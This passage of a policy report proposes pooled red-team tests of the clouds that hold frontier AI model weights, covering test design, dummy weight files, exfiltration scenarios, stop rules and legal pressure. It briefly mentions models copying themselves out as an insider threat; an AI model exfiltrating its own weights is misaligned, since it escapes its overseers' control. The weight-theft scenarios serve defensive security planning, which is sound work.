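Finally, developers have no equivalent of the testing duty, supervising authority or contractual claim on the provider that DORA gives banks. But they can pool for any reason, including to save money, and don't have to show that a test could harm outsiders. They can also move faster. If the contracts were ready, a test with eight weeks of preparation, 12 of attack and six of review would take 26 weeks, less than half the time a bank pool needs. That is optimistic for a first attempt, but if a test lasted well over a year, the developers would change the arrangements being tested before it finished.

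### Pooling by cloud or by developer

Suppose developers A, B and C each keep weights on clouds X, Y and Z. That makes nine pairs of developer and cloud. If testers attacked each pair separately for 12 weeks, the attacks would take 108 weeks in total.

The developers could pool by cloud, with all three testing X together, then Y, then Z. Or they could pool by developer, with one test targeting A's weights on all three clouds, followed by tests for B and C. Either way, three tests cover all nine developer-cloud pairs and take 36 weeks of attack in total. The two approaches need the same number of tests only because there are as many developers as clouds. Five developers on three clouds would need three tests if pooled by cloud or five if pooled by developer.

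Covering a pair doesn't mean testing it thoroughly, and the two groupings are good at finding different things.

| Weakness | Pooling by cloud | Pooling by developer |
|---|---|---|
| One of the host's administrators can reach all three developers' accounts | Likely to find it | May find access to one account and miss the other two |
| One developer's account on a cloud offers a way into another's | Can try it, if both agree | Can't try it, because only one developer takes part |
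| A developer's release system holds logins for all three clouds | May find one login and miss its wider reach | Likely to find it |
| An old copy of the weights sits on a cloud the developer hardly uses | Finds it only in that cloud's test | Likely to find it |
| Somebody can copy the weights as they move between clouds | Sees one end of the transfer | Can follow the whole transfer |

Limited time makes these differences larger. In a 12-week test of cloud X, four weeks on the shared systems would leave eight weeks to split among three developers' setups, or about 2.7 weeks each. In a 12-week test of developer A, four weeks on A's offices and release system would leave about 2.7 weeks for each cloud, and a team is unlikely to get far into a control plane in that time.

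Pooling by cloud is probably the better choice for a first test, mainly because consent would be easier to get. It requires three agreements, one from the host in each of its three tests. Pooling by developer requires nine, because all three hosts must agree to all three tests, and rival clouds would have to take part in the same exercise.

Even without a pool, a developer can look for many of the weaknesses that this choice misses, since its release system and forgotten copies are largely in its own accounts. The EU code would help, because signatories promise to keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. A developer that can't produce this register isn't ready for a pooled test.

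### Directing a test when the host is a rival

Suppose developers A, B and C jointly test a cloud whose owner also sells its own model. A and B rent machines there and run their models themselves. C has handed its model to the owner, which runs it in accounts C can't access.

The three developers should hire a test director with no stake in any of the companies, such as a non-profit security organisation. Under DORA, one of the customers would direct the test, but that would be a mistake here. If A directed it, A would learn about the weaknesses of B and C, and the host would be unlikely to open its control plane to a competitor.

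A public body with its own technical experts could also do it. The chairs of the EU code praised the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting leading experts even though it has no regulation to enforce. Companies might be more willing to show it their weaknesses because it lacks enforcement powers. But a US developer might not want a foreign government's institute to know how to steal its weights, so the companies would have to agree on the country as well as the institution.

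The director would approve the scenarios, settle disputes and be the only person to see everything. Each company would have two people in a common control group. The host's two members should come from its security department, and their confidentiality agreement should forbid them from telling the host's model developers anything about the other companies' systems.

DORA's pooled tests give the provider influence over the tester, but the developers can avoid this. The host signs the contract, so it can enforce the clauses that protect its customers. The developers pay equal shares into an account controlled by the director, who alone can choose or dismiss the tester. A testing company that already advises one of the developers might be too lenient with its client, so it should have to disclose such work. Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and separating auditing from advice.

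These safeguards will reduce an already short list of candidates. *AI Integrity* points out that traditional red teams usually lack expertise in machine learning, and that specialists in attacking AI models may not know how state hackers operate. So the director would probably have to combine people from two companies.

### A dummy file as the flag

The testers must never copy real weights, because the copy would be another target for thieves. Each developer should instead choose a large model whose weights are already public, give it the name of a plausible unreleased model, and store it exactly as it stores its own models' weights. Losing this file would do no harm. A working model is better than a file of random numbers because the developer can run it on the cloud's machines, and the testers can try to copy the weights from memory while it answers requests.

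The dummy needs its own encryption key, so that a tester who obtains it doesn't also get the key to a real model. But the same administrators and access rules must govern both keys. Otherwise one key could be easier to get than the other, and the test would misstate how secure the cloud is. The developer can also slightly alter a few thousand of the dummy's weights, so that it can recognise its own copy later.

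The testers should have to move the whole file, decrypted, to storage that the director controls, not just show that they could have read it, because limits on outgoing data are among the main defences against weight theft. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Requiring a full copy would provide some evidence of how well they work. Copying a two-terabyte file over four weeks takes an average of only 6.6 megabits per second, about as much as a high-definition video stream.

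### Two scenarios

The control-plane scenario assumes that an intruder has deceived one of the host's support engineers. As a leg-up, the host creates an account for an invented engineer with the same permissions as a real one. The testers then try to extend those permissions until they can read the three developers' storage and make the key service release the dummies' keys.

A and B might notice this themselves, for instance if they see an unfamiliar role reading a large file, but C has to rely on the host. The director should therefore record when the host's defenders first notice the intruder and when they tell C. If they catch the intruder within an hour but take three weeks to tell C, the problem is the contract's terms for notifying C rather than the host's detection.

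The other scenario concerns the boundary between developer and cloud. When a developer releases a new version of a model, its release system logs in to the cloud, uploads the weights and loads them onto the servers. Starting from an engineer's laptop at the developer, the testers try to take over the release system and send a second copy of the dummy elsewhere during the upload. The developer sees what looks like a normal release, and the host sees a customer storing a file, which happens constantly. Each company has only part of the evidence, so the test should show whether anyone combines it.

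The testers could repeat this attack with the permissions of an AI agent instead of an engineer's laptop. The EU code requires developers to guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out, and agents already work on some clusters that hold sensitive material. This would add little work, because the testers can use exactly the permissions a real agent has.

### Stopping the attack

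Four rules would protect the other customers and the real weights:

- If the testers gain access to real weights or another customer's data, they record the permission and give it up without opening anything.
- The host can halt work on shared systems immediately if failed logins, or the time needed to start a virtual machine, exceed a limit set beforehand.
- Every leg-up expires after 48 hours unless the director renews it.
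- If the control group can't match an alert to the testers' log within 15 minutes, the testers stop and the defenders treat the intruder as real.

The 15-minute limit is much stricter than a bank would need because a real thief could use the test as cover and copy an entire model over a fast connection in under half an hour. The testers would have to log every action as they take it, in a form the control group can search.

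The host could misuse its right to halt work by stopping testers who are doing well. After each halt, it should have one working day to show the director the measurements that justified stopping. If it can't, the attack resumes and the director tells the developers what happened.

### Who sees which findings

| Finding | Host | Developer affected | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in the host's shared systems | Everything | Impact, time to detection and repair date | The same, because it could affect them too |
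| Weakness in A's own systems | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| Weakness at the boundary between A and the host | Everything about its own side | Everything about its own side, and the impact of the host's | A general warning if they use the same connection |

The director sees all of it and checks that the host's summaries for the developers are accurate. The companies could publicly name the participants and describe the general scenarios. They shouldn't publish how many dummies the testers stole, since competitors could learn too much from that number in a pool of three.

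Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for closing any route to the weights that the testers find. If the host needs longer, the developers can move their newest models to another cloud in the meantime. The host must also search its old logs for anyone who used the same route before the test, because closing the route doesn't recover a copy that somebody has already taken. If the logs don't go back far enough, the host needs to tell the developers.

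### Which attacker the test imitates

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | External reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
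| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An elite outside team with access to designs and code, including tests of insider threats and physical security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies, and repeated attempts to steal weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for unknown flaws |

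These levels are still the right measure for a test of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames them "weight" security levels and adds a parallel set for the techniques and know-how behind a model, without replacing the originals. More detailed versions seem to be on the way, as the agenda of a July 2026 workshop by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on SL5 requirements for AI data centres.

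The pooled test above imitates an SL3 attacker, a well-funded criminal group that has obtained an insider's account. An experienced team might come close to imitating an ordinary operation by an intelligence agency, which belongs to SL4. According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial red teams can generally imitate SL3 attackers and some SL4 attackers, but none can fully simulate the most capable states.

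If the testers fail to get the dummies, that is fairly good evidence that criminals would struggle on the same routes. It doesn't prove that the cloud meets SL3, because two scenarios can cover only a few of the 38 ways to attack weights that RAND lists, which range from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. RAND also warns that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

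A top state attacker has advantages that no lawful 12-week test can reproduce, such as insiders. It can bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get its own candidate hired and wait for a promotion. Testers can't lawfully blackmail anybody, and 12 weeks is barely enough time to get through a recruitment process. A leg-up can give testers the access a corrupt engineer would have, which shows how much that person could take, but not whether background checks or suspicious colleagues would have caught them.

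A state can also tamper with a chip or a software update before it reaches the data centre. The testers have no permission to break into the host's suppliers. The host could plant an altered component in one of its own servers to see whether its inspectors find it, but that would not test the supplier's own defences.

A state can also take longer than the testers. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A state that took a year to copy the two-terabyte dummy would need only 0.5 megabits per second, a thirteenth of the testers' rate. It could wait for a careless change of settings, or use flaws it had found years earlier for another operation.

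Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the testers some of these advantages, including insider credentials, access to the building, full knowledge of the design and a position in the network that an unknown flaw might have provided. This is the best substitute available, as long as everyone interprets the result correctly. For example, the director might report that testers with an administrator's account copied the file in nine days and went unnoticed until the seventh. That would be useful to know, but the test would not show how easily a state could get the account.

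Experts disagree about what would stop such a state. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operations. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities to achieve it. Nobody should present a test of an ordinary shared cloud as evidence of SL5.

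### Legal and contractual pressure

The EU code puts the most specific pressure on developers. According to the European Commission, its security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they want to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They don't have to promise protection against states unless they expect states to attack. They also commit to encrypting stored weights, using confidential computing "as appropriate", and getting regular outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate. A developer with a large security department can argue that it doesn't need those reviews.

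The code's reporting rules may be more useful. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, and normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and these could include the results of a pooled test. The AI Office could also ask a developer whose security goal names criminal groups why it has never had testers imitate them on its partner clouds. But the code covers a cloud company only for the models it develops, not for those it hosts for other developers.

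Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could probably use these powers to find out how a developer protects its weights on a partner cloud, but the power to evaluate a model hardly extends to ordering a covert attack on another company's control plane.

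Designating AI developers under DORA would add little, because a Lead Overseer can only recommend a test and oversees only services to financial firms.

That leaves the developers' bargaining power as large customers. Their best leverage is their control over where their newest weights go. Hosts want to offer the strongest models to their own customers, so a developer could withhold its best model from a host until the host accepts a pooled test. Three developers asking together would be more persuasive, although they should get advice on competition law first and limit their joint demands to security.

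### Alternatives to a pooled test

The simplest alternative is for each host to use its own red team and share the reports. But the host would then choose what to attack and what to report, as with banks.

Dummy files would help with this too. Each developer could plant one and ask the host's red team to steal it, without warning anyone. The developer would learn whether its staff noticed, and the team would have to produce the file to prove it had got in. If the team failed, the developer couldn't tell whether it had tried hard enough. But the test needs only two companies and could start within weeks, so developers should probably ask for it whether or not they also want a pooled test.

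The case for government-run tests is strongest when the potential attackers are states. Gekker and colleagues argue that testers who can draw on real intelligence produce better assessments than commercial testers. They also suggest testing continuously, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every reactor. Mitch and colleagues rate compulsory government standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also rate them the most burdensome for industry.

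One objection to government testing is that an intelligence service that finds a way into a big cloud may prefer to keep it open for its own use. A civilian agency with a legal duty to report every weakness to the host would be safer. A US law on AI developers would also have to cover their hosts expressly, or the government's testers could have to stop at the control plane too. Such a law could take years to pass, so a voluntary pool is more useful in the meantime. Once the government can run tests, it should take over the scenarios that imitate attacks by states.

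Developers, like banks, should have audits before a pooled test. An auditor can check the register of copies, the age of the keys and the list of people who can approve new software. Auditors still need an agreed standard to check against. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) offers basic recommendations. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and adds protection against states in later phases. But nobody has yet shown that AI companies with good audit results suffer fewer break-ins, and Gekker and colleagues call for research on this. Pooled tests could contribute to that research. If the testers easily stole the dummies from companies with excellent audits, the auditors would need to change what they check.

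A developer could also spend the money on reducing the risk its host poses. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to the systems that run their models. If it works, an intruder in the control plane should get only encrypted weights. Gekker and colleagues also propose a sealed hardware module that would hold the weights and do all the computing, but they expect it to take several years.

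For most developers who can afford only one, confidential computing is probably a better investment than a pooled test. It would also make a later test more valuable, because the control-plane scenario would then check a specific promise, that testers with full control of the host's administration systems still can't reach the dummy's key.
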